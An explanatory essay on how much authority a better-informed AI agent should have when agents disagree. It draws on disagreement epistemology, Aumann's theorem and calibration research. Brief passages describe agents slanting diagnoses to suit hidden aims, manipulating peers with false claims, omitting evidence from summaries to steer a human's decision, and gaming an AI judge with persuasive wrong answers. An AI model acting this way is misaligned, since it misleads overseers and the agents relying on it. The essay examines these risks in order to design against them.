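# Should better-informed AI systems get more authority when AI agents disagree?

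## What it means for one AI agent to have authority over another

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by using tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and choosing its next step based on the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Companies now often assign several agents to one problem, and the agents sometimes disagree. A vote, a judge, a leading agent or a person then has to settle the disagreement. Authority is the degree to which one agent's judgment determines what the group believes or does. Philosophers of disagreement, voting theorists and economists who study firms have long asked when a better-informed party should have more authority, and engineers who build teams of agents now face the same question.

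Suppose the checkout page of an online shop stops working at 2:10 one morning, and the company's four AI agents look for the cause. Engineers call this root cause analysis, which means finding the fault that started a failure after the failure has spread through many connected parts. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) describes the usual evidence as telemetry, meaning logs, metrics and traces (a trace follows one request from service to service). Three of the agents have read the application's error messages and the release history, and they blame a software update that went out at 2:00. Only the fourth, the network agent, has read the network logs, which show that a link between two racks of servers started dropping data at 1:55, so it blames a cable. If the network agent is right but each agent has one vote, it loses three to one, the company rolls back harmless software, and the checkout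 stays down.

### Forms of authority

The smallest change to the rule is to make the network agent's vote heavier. Against three votes of weight 1 it needs a weight above 3 to carry the decision alone. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *mABC*, designed a system for almost exactly this job, in which seven agents diagnose faults and any of them can call a weighted vote on another's answer. An agent's weight is the product of two numbers, one for how actively it takes part and one for its "expertise", and the designers cap each number at 1.5. No weight can therefore exceed 2.25. The network agent, even at that cap, would hold 2.25 out of 5.25 against three colleagues of weight 1, or 43%, which falls short of the 50% threshold that the paper gives as an example. The designers put the cap there to stop any one agent from dominating, and in this outage it would also stop the only agent with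 the evidence. (The log-odds weight, which is the logarithm of p/(1-p) for an agent that is right with probability p, has no such ceiling.)

A casting vote gives an agent limited authority because it only settles ties. When the other three agents all vote against the network agent, its casting vote has no effect. If one of them switches sides, the vote is tied at two to two and the casting vote decides the outcome.

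A veto lets its holder block an option but not choose another. The network agent could stop the rollback but could not send a technician to the cable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives a reason to doubt that this is the cautious arrangement. Someone who is unsure about a claim can believe it, disbelieve it or suspend judgment, but they can only take an action or not take it, and suspending judgment comes to much the same as not taking it. An agent that vetoes the rollback while the group keeps deliberating has in effect chosen to leave the checkout page down for another hour.

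Authority can also lie with an agent that never investigated the fault. A judge is the person or model that decides after hearing the agents, and it needs no prior view about cables or updates. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a set-up in which 45 agents searched open-source software for security flaws and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on whether each flaw was new and valid. An overseer is an AI system with a wider role than a judge. It reviews, ranks, directs or blocks the work of other AI systems. In the outage, an overseer might decide which agent reads which logs, and therefore which agent has evidence to present.

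Another form of authority is the power to act alone. If the network agent has the access rights to move traffic off the bad link and does so at 2:15, before anyone has voted, the other agents' opinions no longer matter much. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives ordinary examples of this power, such as restarting a service or changing a job's configuration, and asks whether the agent's authority matches its task and whether someone can see a consequential change before it takes effect. How much this power matters depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework for how AI systems and people should hand tasks to one another, calls for stricter limits on irreversible steps, such as deleting a database, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. Moving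 traffic to another link is easy to reverse, but wiping a server to reinstall its software may not be.

The economists Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They argue that real authority depends on who has which information. Suppose a tired on-call engineer has the final say on whether to roll back a change, and she reads a five-line summary that one of the agents wrote. If that agent leaves out the network logs, she will almost certainly approve the rollback. The engineer has the right to decide, but the agent controls the decision through its summary. An organisation chart, or a prompt that names one agent the leader, is therefore poor evidence of which agent has real authority.

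### Private evidence and better reasoning

The network agent has an informational advantage, which can mean that it has relevant evidence the other agents lack or that it draws better conclusions from evidence they all share. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Elga (2006) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster. Someone who trusts her completely defers to both her information and her judgment, and either can fail without the other. She may have all the data but be too drunk to interpret it, or she may be sober and skilled but not know that her listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives more everyday examples. A friend who doubts Christensen's account of what he ate for breakfast lacks his memory of the meal, while a friend who thinks her son is the best violinist in the school has heard the same playing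 as everyone else and judged it badly.

An agent can often share its private evidence. The network agent posts the forty lines in which the link begins to fail, and the other three read them. All four now have the same evidence, so the reason for giving the network agent a heavier vote no longer applies, at least for this outage. When sharing evidence is this easy, it is usually better than giving one agent extra authority, because the others can check the lines themselves and may notice something the network agent missed.

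Agents can't always share evidence easily. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, call knowledge "specific" when it is costly to transfer, and they study how that cost affects who makes which decisions in firms and markets. Network logs may be too long for another agent to take in at once, or a security policy may bar other agents from reading them. In such cases it can make more sense to let the agent that has the evidence decide than to send the evidence to another agent.

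Posting the lines also doesn't guarantee that anyone will give them enough weight. *Consilience* (2026) describes what psychologists who study human groups call common-information bias, in which members mention and repeat facts that several of them know more than facts that only one of them knows. Three agents that keep returning to the 2:00 update can overlook a single message about a cable. The standard test for this problem is the hidden profile. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) formally defines it as a task in which every agent gets some shared information, the rest is divided among them, and no agent can reach the correct decision from its own information alone. The outage is a milder case, since the network agent might well find the cable on its own.

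Better reasoning does not transfer in this way. Even if all four agents have read every log, the network agent may be the only one to work out that a fault which began at 1:55 cannot be the result of an update at 2:00. It can write down that argument, which is short enough for the others to check. But the others do not gain the ability that produced it, and next week's fault may need a chain of forty steps that they cannot follow. They then have to decide how far to trust a conclusion they cannot verify, which is harder than reading a log file.

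An agent can easily have better evidence without being better at reasoning, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists evidence and cognitive ability among the factors that affect how likely someone is to be right, along with background knowledge, time, attention and bias. A person who is ahead on one may be behind on another. The network agent might be the weakest reasoner of the four. It would then be like the drunk forecaster, and it would be sensible to use its logs but discount its diagnosis.

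This also helps to pin down deference, which means adopting another's judgment in place of one's own instead of weighing it with other evidence. Elga gives an exact version. Let P be the listener's probabilities, P′ the advisor's, and H some claim, here that the cable has failed. To treat the advisor as an "expert" is to have

P(H | the advisor has P′) = P′(H).

If the network agent puts the cable at 90%, so does the listener. Now suppose that the listener knows a fact X which the network agent does not: a technician moved all checkout traffic off that link at midnight. Copying the 90% would be a mistake. The listener can still trust the network agent's reasoning, though, by asking what that agent would conclude if someone told it about the technician. Elga calls this treating the advisor as a "guru":

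P(H | the advisor has P′) = P′(H | X).

In this case, the listener defers to the other agent's judgment rather than its information. An AI agent can often test for this by sending its information to another agent and asking again.

### Measuring and comparing agents

Any rule that favours the better-informed agent needs a way to identify that agent. An agent's accuracy is the share of questions of a given kind that it answers correctly, and its track record is its measured accuracy on past questions. For example, an agent that named the right cause in 80 of 100 past outages has a track record of 80%. The kind of question matters because an agent's results on 100 software faults are weak evidence of how well it will diagnose cable faults.

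Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the network agent reports 90% confidence about many outages and is right about nine out of ten of them, it is well calibrated. An agent that is right only 60% of the time is also well calibrated if it reports 60% confidence, and it is still useful because the others know how far to rely on it.

Error correlation is the tendency of agents to be wrong on the same questions. The three agents that blame the update have read the same release history, and if they also run on the same model, they will probably blame recent updates for the same outages, rightly or wrongly. A group's number of effective votes is the number of independent voters that would provide as much information as the group does. If the three agents always make identical mistakes, they have one effective vote between them, and their three-to-one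 majority is effectively a tie.

Researchers use the word "debate" for two different procedures. In a discussion, which many papers call multi-agent debate, agents read one another's answers and revise their own. For example, the network agent posts its log lines, the other three agents reconsider, and the group votes again. In debate proper, one agent argues for the update and another for the cable, and a separate judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one agent argues for an answer and no one opposes it.

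### Two opposite mistakes

A rule for settling disagreements can give the better-informed agent too little authority, as the plain vote does in the outage, or so much that the others follow it even when it is wrong or has a different goal. For example, the network agent may misread a maintenance notice as a cable fault. Or its operators may reward it for keeping new releases online, which gives it a reason to blame a cable whether or not one has failed.

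An agent with such a motive might also turn to manipulation, which is changing another's judgment by methods that work as well for false conclusions as for true ones. Falsely claiming that the chief engineer already agrees is manipulation, but posting the log lines is not, since genuine logs would not show a fault on a healthy link. A wide gap in standing makes obedience more likely even without deception. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation for differences in experience and rank so steep that junior members stop voicing their doubts. They suggest that AI agents may likewise be reluctant to challenge a request.

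Changing an agent's fixed weight cannot prevent both the mistake of overruling it when it is right and the mistake of following it when it is wrong. If the network agent has a fixed weight of 4, it wins tonight, when it is right about the cable, and again next week, when it has misread the maintenance notice. Anthropic makes the same point about trust in general, arguing that an agent that becomes more sceptical to protect itself from liars also becomes more likely to dismiss a lone dissenter who has the facts. Human institutions address this problem by making trust conditional. In Anthropic's example, courts discount the testimony of interested parties but still protect the lone witness.

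Authority can also become entrenched, meaning that it persists after its justification has gone, often because its holder shapes the evidence about its own performance. The expertise number in the system that Zhang and colleagues built carries some of this risk. An agent's number rises by 0.01 when its vote matches the group's decision and falls by 0.01 when it does not, regardless of what is later found to have broken. Each time the network agent is right but loses the vote, it therefore loses a little weight, while the three agents that outvoted it gain some, up to the cap. After enough nights like this one, the network agent would have the lowest expertise number of the four.

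Until recently, these problems mostly affected research prototypes. In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released products on the same day for managing teams of agents that divide up work, according to Ars Technica's *AI companies want you to stop chatting with bots and start managing* (2026). *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes a wider shift of attention from single agents to teams, in the hope that teams can do work that now requires people to coordinate. Agents also check one another's work. Cognition has its coding agent, Devin, go back and forth with a reviewing agent over new code so that they fix most bugs before a human opens it. If the two disagree about whether a line is a bug, the human may see only the version preferred by the agent with more authority.

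## When knowing more justifies having the last word

Before the company gives the network agent more authority, it needs to find out why that agent disagrees with the other three. The agents may have different evidence, some may reason from it better than others, or they may have different aims. Whether the network agent's vote should count for more depends on which of these is the cause.

### Finding out why the agents disagree

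A language model picks its words partly at random, so an agent can blame the cable on one run and the update on the next. Konigsberg, in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, counts this as "pseudo-disagreement", because nothing about the world differs between the two runs. Operators can check for it by running each agent several times, which is worth doing before they look for a deeper cause. If the network agent blames the cable in five runs and the update in another five, its answer on any single run means very little.

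If each agent keeps repeating its own answer, the operators can show all four the same files and ask again. If the other three then change their answer to the cable, the agents disagreed because they had seen different evidence. Sharing the files has resolved that, so no agent needs a heavier vote.

If the agents still disagree after reading the same files, they may differ in skill. When the others cannot check an agent's written reasoning, the group has to rely on how often each agent has been right about this kind of fault. Giving agents with better records a heavier vote makes the most sense in this case.

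Differing aims are harder to spot because they can look like a disagreement about facts. Two agents may both put the chance of a cable fault at 70% and still disagree about the rollback, because one gives more weight to reopening the checkout and the other to protecting orders already in the queue. Knowing more about networks doesn't settle which matters more, and whoever sets the company's priorities should decide. Asking each agent for its probability separately from its recommendation usually reveals the difference in aims.

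An agent may also slant its diagnosis to suit its aims. If the network agent's instructions tell it to keep new releases online, the operators can give the same logs to a copy of the model without that instruction. If the copy consistently blames the update, that is a strong sign that the instruction, not the logs, produced the original answer. This test misses any aim the model acquired in training, since the copy would have it too. Giving an agent more authority is the wrong response to a slanted diagnosis, because an agent with a different goal can use its better information to mislead the others.

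### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that honest disagreement between two people cannot last under certain conditions. Each person starts with a prior, the probability they give a claim before seeing their own evidence, and ends with a posterior, the probability they give it afterwards. If they have the same prior and their posteriors are common knowledge, then their posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that each knows both posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The two people may have quite different evidence and need not share it.

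To prove this, let C be the set of situations that their common knowledge leaves open, p the shared prior, and q₁ and q₂ the two posteriors. The first person's possible evidence divides C into separate cases, and their posterior must be q₁ in each case, or q₁ would not be common knowledge. Since p(claim | C) is an average of the posteriors in those cases, it also equals q₁. The same argument for the other person gives p(claim | C) = q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

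Two agents can know each other's probability estimates and still disagree. Aumann shows this with four equally likely states, which can stand for four possible causes of an outage: a cable, a router, an update or a database. Suppose that cable and database faults return after a restart and the others do not, and that each agent estimates how likely the fault is to return. A hardware agent can tell only whether the fault lies in hardware (cable or router) or software (update or database). A database agent can tell only whether the database is at fault.

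The cable has failed. The hardware agent has narrowed the cause to two possibilities and gives the claim a probability of 1/2. The database agent has ruled out only the database, which leaves three possibilities, and gives the claim a probability of 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, but they still disagree because the database agent can't be sure that the hardware agent knows the 1/3 figure. As far as the database agent knows, the update could be at fault, in which case the hardware agent would still be considering the database as a possible cause.

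Now the agents speak in turn. The database agent announces 1/3, from which the hardware agent learns that the database is fine. If the fault were in software, only the update would remain as a possible cause, and the hardware agent would drop to 0. It repeats 1/2 instead, so the database agent learns that the fault is in hardware and also moves to 1/2. An agent can therefore convey information by repeating its estimate. A system that collects each agent's confidence once and then counts votes stops before the agents can learn from each other this way.

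Aumann's other example shows how little one can learn from a single confidence figure. Two people know nothing about a coin's bias, so they treat every bias as equally likely. Each tosses it once, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3, and once they compare figures both move to 1/2. But someone who had tossed the coin four times and seen three heads would also report 2/3. If neither person knows how many tosses the other made, neither knows how far to move. Aumann's result implies that they will still agree eventually if they keep exchanging revised figures, but reporting the number of tosses would be much quicker. The network agent should likewise report how many log lines support its 90% and how many separate devices they came from.

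AI agents can fail every condition of the theorem. Models trained on much the same text may not share a prior. Konigsberg points out that the nearest thing a model has to a prior is its weights, the numbers that training sets. Two models trained on identical text can end up with different weights if they start from different random points. Two copies of one model come closest to a common prior. The theorem also requires each agent to update consistently, but a language model may contradict itself when a question is rephrased. Agents can usually read one another's messages, but Aumann notes that announced figures become common knowledge only if the parties trust each other.

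Konigsberg goes further and argues that language models have no beliefs at all, so a disagreement between two of them is information about the models and not about the world. This seems too strong, since a thermometer has no beliefs either and its reading is still evidence about the temperature. If an agent picks correctly between two causes 80% of the time, its answer shifts the odds by a factor of four, whether or not it has beliefs. Konigsberg's argument also applies less well to agents with tools than to two models answering the same prompt, because the network agent has read something the others have not, which is private information in Aumann's sense.

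The theorem is therefore most useful for diagnosing disagreements. If two agents exchange figures several times and still disagree, at least one of the theorem's conditions has failed, and the operators can look for the one that did. Agreement does not guarantee that the agents are right, since two agents with the same bad prior will agree on a wrong answer.

### Pooling evidence compared with deferring

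A small calculation shows what a group loses when it follows its best-informed member instead of combining everyone's evidence. Suppose that either X or Y is true and that both are equally likely at the start. Each agent receives independent signals that point to the true option 70% of the time. Agent A has two signals for X, and agent B has one signal for Y. Each signal for X multiplies the odds on X by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, so for A

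odds on X = (7/3)² = 49/9, which is a probability of 49/58, or 84.5%.

B's signal multiplies the odds by 3/7. Combining all three gives

odds on X = 49/9 × 3/7 = 7/3, which is a probability of 70%.

If B defers to A, the pair picks the right option, X, but with too much confidence. That does no harm if they only have to name the more likely cause. But if the company wipes a server only when its agents are at least 80% sure, deferring would lead to a wipe that pooling would avoid. Averaging the two agents' probabilities for X, 84.5% and 30%, gives about 57%, which is too low.

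Deferring to the best-informed agent can also lead to the wrong option. If agents C and D each add one signal for Y, independent of B's, the group has two signals for X and three for Y, so the pooled answer is Y at 70%. A still knows more than any other agent, but a plain vote gets the better answer. If B, C and D have all read the same signal, however, the group has only one signal for Y, and the pooled answer is X again, at 70%. The three agents in the outage that read the same release history may be in this position.

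Over many questions, A's extra signal doesn't by itself make A more accurate than B. A's two signals are both right 49% of the time, both wrong 9%, and split the other 42%, when A can only guess. A is therefore right 70% of the time, the same as B with its single signal. Pooling the three signals and following the majority raises accuracy to 78.4%. The pair can match this without sharing any signals if B defers to A whenever A's two signals agree, and A defers to B whenever they don't. An agent's authority can therefore sensibly depend on how strong its evidence is on the question at hand.

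### Replacing one's own judgment or adding to it

A listener that can't read an adviser's evidence or follow its argument has only the adviser's answer and track record to go on. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski argue that an authority's judgment should then replace the listener's own reasons, which is called pre-emption. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this idea to AI and presents the track-record argument for it, according to which you should adopt the answer of an adviser that reliably does better than you, because mixing in your own view risks making you less accurate.

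Suppose the adviser answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the listener 70%, with independent errors. They disagree on 34 questions in every 100, and the adviser is right on 27 of those. A listener that always follows the adviser gets 90% right. One that overrules the adviser in a random half of their disagreements gets only 80%.

On the rival total-evidence view, the adviser's answer is a strong reason that the listener should combine with its own. With the same numbers, the two are right on 63 of the 66 questions where they agree, or about 95%. When they disagree, the adviser is right about 79% of the time. A listener that discards its own view is 90% confident in both cases. It always chooses the same answer as a listener that keeps its own view, but only the second listener can tell which answers need another check. The track-record argument is right about which answer to choose,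 but it doesn't show that the listener's own judgment is worthless.

Lange defends a total-evidence view for people who use AI systems, and thinks AI makes the standard objections to pre-emption stronger. An adviser may not have considered everything the listener knows, and people who have often seen an AI system succeed may assume that it has. People who always defer may find it hard to notice that a source has become unreliable, particularly if its answers show no doubt. And if the system gives an answer without reasons, a doctor who drops her own reasoning is left with none. These last two points apply less well to language models, whose answers often express doubt and can include an argument, though that argument may not be what produced the answer.

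Lange's rule is to defer to a reliable system by default but to withhold or revisit that deference in four situations. In the outage, the other agents should hesitate if the fault lies outside the area where the network agent has been tested, if that agent has shown a bias or a recurring error, if an equally reliable source disagrees with it, or if they know something that it probably hasn't considered. This is closer to pre-emption than the name "total evidence" suggests, because the listener follows the system outside those four situations. The rule doesn't specify how much to adjust confidence when one of them arises. In the example of A and B, A hasn't considered B's signal, and multiplying the odds shows that confidence should fall from 84.5% to 70%.

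How to defer also depends on whether the adviser has better evidence or better skill. Elga draws this distinction, and so does Hall (2004) in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*. Lange suggests that a user with new evidence should give it to the system and ask again, which amounts to treating the system as one of Elga's gurus.

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable in either form. If his weather forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude she was crazy. For ordinary cases, he proposes that a listener set aside its reasoning about the disputed question and ask how likely it would have thought it was to be right in such a disagreement. If two people who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280, the one who got $28 can be confident, because an answer that looks absurd is usually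 wrong. Under the same rule, a listener gives more weight to an adviser it already had reason to consider more reliable.

The reason for giving one agent the last word has to come from outside the disagreement. Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If one of them were 70% confident of being right each time they disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements she would think she had been right in about seventy and was clearly the better judge. Yet her only evidence would be her own opinions. Zhang and colleagues' fault-finding system makes a group version of this mistake when it raises an agent's expertise number for voting with the majority.

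### Whether knowledge justifies power

Good reason to believe an adviser does not by itself justify letting it decide. Political philosophers have long argued about the step from believing to deferring, because it leads towards epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. John Stuart Mill wanted every citizen to have a vote and educated citizens to have more than one. Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), treats this as probably the strongest version of epistocracy. He accepts that education helps people to rule well but still rejects the extra votes.

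Estlund's best-known objection, from his short Cato Unbound essay *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), is that people move from "I know best" to "I should rule" without any principle that connects the two. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, we could decide whether Catholics had a right to rule just by deciding whether Catholicism was true. Estlund thinks power over others needs a justification that a wide range of reasonable people could accept, including many who are mistaken.

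Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, tries to avoid the fallacy by arguing from incompetence. He imagines a jury that convicts a defendant after ignoring the trial. He argues that nobody should enforce that verdict, even if it happens to be correct, because the jury reached it in an unacceptable way. Elections also impose serious decisions on people by force, so Brennan concludes that voters should have to show basic competence, perhaps by passing an exam. He says this stops incompetent people from being the boss without making experts the boss.

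That answers Estlund's logical point, but the distinction matters less in a small group. If the company takes away three agents' votes because they know nothing about networks, the network agent decides everything, just as if the company had put it in charge.

Estlund also raises what he calls the demographic objection. Even if education improves judgment, the educated group may have other features that make its judgment worse. For example, it may contain more people of one class or race and share their biases. A government could correct for class, race and religion by choosing a representative sample of the educated. But a reasonable person could still suspect a bias that nobody can measure or has thought of. Estlund thinks this suspicion defeats the proposal, because its justification must be acceptable to every reasonable person.

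Brennan accepts that a voter exam would fail this test. He replies that letting incompetent people vote is also unjust, and that the exam is the lesser injustice. Mulligan argues that Estlund's standard is too demanding, since it would rule out democracy too. Landa and Pevnick (2019) reject the choice between the two systems, arguing that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a kind of rule by the knowledgeable, by means to which Estlund's objections do not apply.

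### What carries over to AI agents

Much of this dispute is about what governments owe citizens. An AI agent that diagnoses outages has no claim to a vote, so the company can give it less weight without a justification the agent could accept. But when the agents' decision binds people, the company needs a justification those people could accept. If agents decide which customers lose access to their accounts, for example, those customers can ask what gives the best-informed agent authority over them, and a high accuracy score is not a full answer.

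The demographic objection is partly about accuracy, and that part applies well to AI agents. An agent that learned from one manufacturer's manuals might diagnose most faults better than other agents and still overlook the faults that the manuals leave out. Operators can check for such flaws more easily than governments can, because they can run an agent on thousands of past outages and look for patterns in its mistakes, but they can't test for a flaw that nobody has imagined. Estlund thinks a reasonable suspicion of such a flaw is enough to reject giving better-informed citizens more political power, but with AI agents it is a reason to keep giving some weight to those with different training.

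Estlund also discusses Aristotle's point that the wisest member of a group may still decide better with others. The best test-taker in a class will usually score higher when working with the next few best than when working alone. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, adds that the choice of who decides can change which options are available, so a less expert group with good options may do better than an expert with poor ones. For example, if only the network agent proposes repairs, every repair on the list may involve the network.

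The most useful part of Brennan's argument is that each decision must be competent. If a jury ignored the evidence, it doesn't help the defendant that the same jurors decided every other case well. Similarly, an agent that has been right 95% of the time should not have the last word on an outage whose network logs it didn't open. Operators can often check this in the agent's record of tool calls, which shows the files it opened.

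Viehoff's account of authority in *Authority and Expertise* (2016) needs little change to fit AI agents. He argues that the only good case for obeying an expert is that doing so makes up for one's own unreliability. In his example, a passenger has a heart attack on a plane, and a doctor who can't perform the treatment herself tells another passenger what to do. The other passenger should obey because that is the best way to save a life. The doctor's authority depends on an aim he already has, and she needs no special insight into whether the life is worth saving. The network agent's authority over how to restore the checkout can work the same way, while the company decides how much risk to accept.

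Viehoff distinguishes authority based on expertise from authority that comes with an office. When a group needs someone to decide quickly so that its members don't work against each other, they should follow whoever holds the post, even if someone else knows more. Expertise can be a good reason to choose one agent for the post, but the others follow it because the group needs a single decision. If an outage requires four agents to restart services in the right order, a coordinator of average skill may be better than four experts who each follow their own plan.

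On Viehoff's account, an expert's directives help only if the people who follow them can identify the expert more reliably than they can judge the question themselves. Suppose a group gets 80% of its diagnoses right without help. It can instead follow one of two advisers, one of whom is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, but it isn't sure which is which. Its accuracy would then be 0.9r + 0.5(1 − r), where r is the probability that it picks the better adviser. This is above 80% only when r is above 75%, so a group with a lower chance of picking the better adviser should keep making its own diagnoses.

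Whether a group can meet this standard depends on the kind of question. Viehoff can't make shoes, but he can recognise a good shoemaker because he can tell whether the shoes fit. He can't check moral judgment the same way, because he can assess someone's past moral decisions only by his own moral views. Diagnosing an outage is more like making shoes, because a technician can later inspect the cable. But no inspection will show which agent was right about whether to risk losing queued orders to reopen the checkout an hour sooner, because that is partly a moral question.

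## Measuring which agent is better informed

The company can use several signals to judge which of its four agents is the best adviser: how often each agent has been right, its stated confidence, signs of confidence inside the model, and labels such as "network expert". Some of these signals predict correct answers much better than others, and some are very easy to fake.

### Track records

To measure a track record, the company gives an agent the files from past outages whose causes technicians have confirmed, and counts how often it names the right cause. Suppose the network agent gets 80 out of 100. Its true accuracy could be somewhat higher or lower, because another 100 outages would give a slightly different score. Statisticians often estimate the range with the Wilson interval:

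(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of outages, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If an agent is right on 80 of 100 outages, the interval is 71% to 87%. The agent's log-odds weight is 1.4 if its accuracy is exactly 80%, but it could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.9 across that interval.

| Correct diagnoses | 95% interval for accuracy | Log-odds weight |
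|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% | 0.0 to 2.8 |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | 0.9 to 1.9 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% | 1.2 to 1.5 |

After ten outages, the company can't rule out that the agent does no better than a coin toss on a choice between two causes.

Comparing two agents is easier if both diagnose the same outages. Suppose a second agent gets 72 of the 100 right. If exactly one agent was right on 12 of the outages, the network agent was right on 10 of those and the other agent on 2. Two equally good agents would produce a split that uneven about 4% of the time. If exactly one was right on 40 outages, the split is 24 to 16, an imbalance that luck would produce about a quarter of the time. Picking the top scorer from a large pool also tends to overstate its accuracy. If ten agents are all 75% accurate, the best of them will score about 82 out of 100 by luck, so the company should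 test the winner again on new outages.

An agent's track record can make it look better informed than it is. Its model may have been trained on the incident reports and memorized the answers, or the agent may be able to pick easy cases. The company can prevent both by randomly assigning the agent outages that happened after its model's training ended.

Grading is harder when no technician has confirmed the cause and an AI judge marks the answers instead. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that raw scores from such a judge are generally biased. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. An agent that is right 80% of the time then scores 76%. If the company knows the judge's error rates, it can recover the true figure:

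accuracy = (0.76 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 80%

Learning those rates requires answers that people have checked. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes combining a small set of these answers with a much larger set that only the judge has marked.

The correction can fail when the company applies it to a different agent. Suppose another agent is right only half the time but writes so persuasively that the judge accepts half of its wrong answers. It scores 70%, and the same formula adjusts that to 71%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates can depend on the work it reads, so rates measured on one agent can't be assumed to hold for another. An agent that learns to write convincing wrong answers can therefore improve its track record without becoming more accurate.

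### Accuracy on the question at hand

An overall score can hide large differences between kinds of question. The network agent's 80 correct diagnoses might consist of 68 out of 80 software faults and 12 out of 20 hardware faults, or 85% accuracy on software and 60% on hardware. The hardware score is more relevant to a cable fault, but it is much less certain than the overall score, because 12 out of 20 gives an interval of 39% to 78%. A sensible compromise is to start from the overall score and move towards the hardware score as results on hardware faults accumulate.

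Even within one subject, the better agent can change from question to question. In *Knowledge Is More Than Performance* (2025), Sheffer, Miron and colleagues paired medical students with GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and analysed 562 multiple-choice questions that the students had chosen to discuss with it. Before any discussion, the stronger partner in each pair, usually the model, averaged 77% and the weaker one 53%. But on the roughly 20% of questions where the stronger partner had low confidence, the weaker partner was more accurate. Switching to the weaker partner's answer at the best confidence cut-off would have raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, which is an upper limit because the correct answers were used to find that cut-off.

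The researchers found almost none of this when they paired three leading AI models of the time, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. The same calculation gave a possible gain of only 0.3 points, which they attribute to the models' knowledge being much the same. A company whose agents run on similar models therefore shouldn't expect a weaker agent to do better whenever a stronger one is unsure. The network agent may still be an exception, because it has read logs that the others haven't.

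Software can learn to estimate each agent's competence on a given question if it has enough solved examples. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) trains a conventional machine-learning model to score every language model's answer to a question, then selects the highest-scoring answer.

### Stated and internal confidence

It is easy to ask an agent how confident it is, but the agent can give a falsely high number. Internal confidence is harder to measure. If the company can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words, it can compare the probabilities of "cable" and "update". Otherwise, the company can run the agent several times and count how often the agent gives the same answer, as Sheffer and colleagues did with five runs per question.

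A model's stated confidence often disagrees with the probability it gives its answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 openly available models on eight tasks with fixed answer options. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the study compared that rating with the probability the model gave its chosen answer. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Models trained to follow instructions were more overconfident than versions without that training, with an average gap between stated confidence and accuracy of 29 percentage points, compared with 19 for the other versions.

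Adding praise, criticism or even irrelevant text to the prompt made the models report more confidence and weakened the link between their reports and their internal probabilities. Whoever writes an agent's prompt can therefore make the agent sound surer without giving it new information.

Internal confidence isn't a direct measure of accuracy either. An agent that misreads a log the same way every time will blame the cable in all ten of ten runs. A developer could also train a model to give consistent answers whether or not they are right, although this takes more effort than changing a number in a reply.

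Another option is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether a claim is true. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared probes with the models' own yes-or-no answers. Two models both accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time, and two probes did so 9.1% of the time. But a probe needs access to the model's internals and a set of claims that people have labelled true or false.

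Stated confidence can still be useful in a vote. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap OpenAI model, Zhang and colleagues took 16 answers to each question. A plain majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each answer by whether the model called itself very confident, moderately confident or uncertain raised this to 75.3%, and weighting by a confidence score from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%. But all 16 answers came from one model, so a score of 9 probably meant about the same thing each time, whereas different models may use the scale very differently.

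### Correcting each agent's confidence

Engineers correct overconfidence by comparing past confidence with past results. Histogram binning replaces a stated confidence with the share of past answers at about that confidence that were right. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve to the same data. Temperature scaling divides a model's internal scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities, which makes an overconfident model less sure of everything. Engineers usually fit these corrections once, so the corrections can become inaccurate when the questions change.

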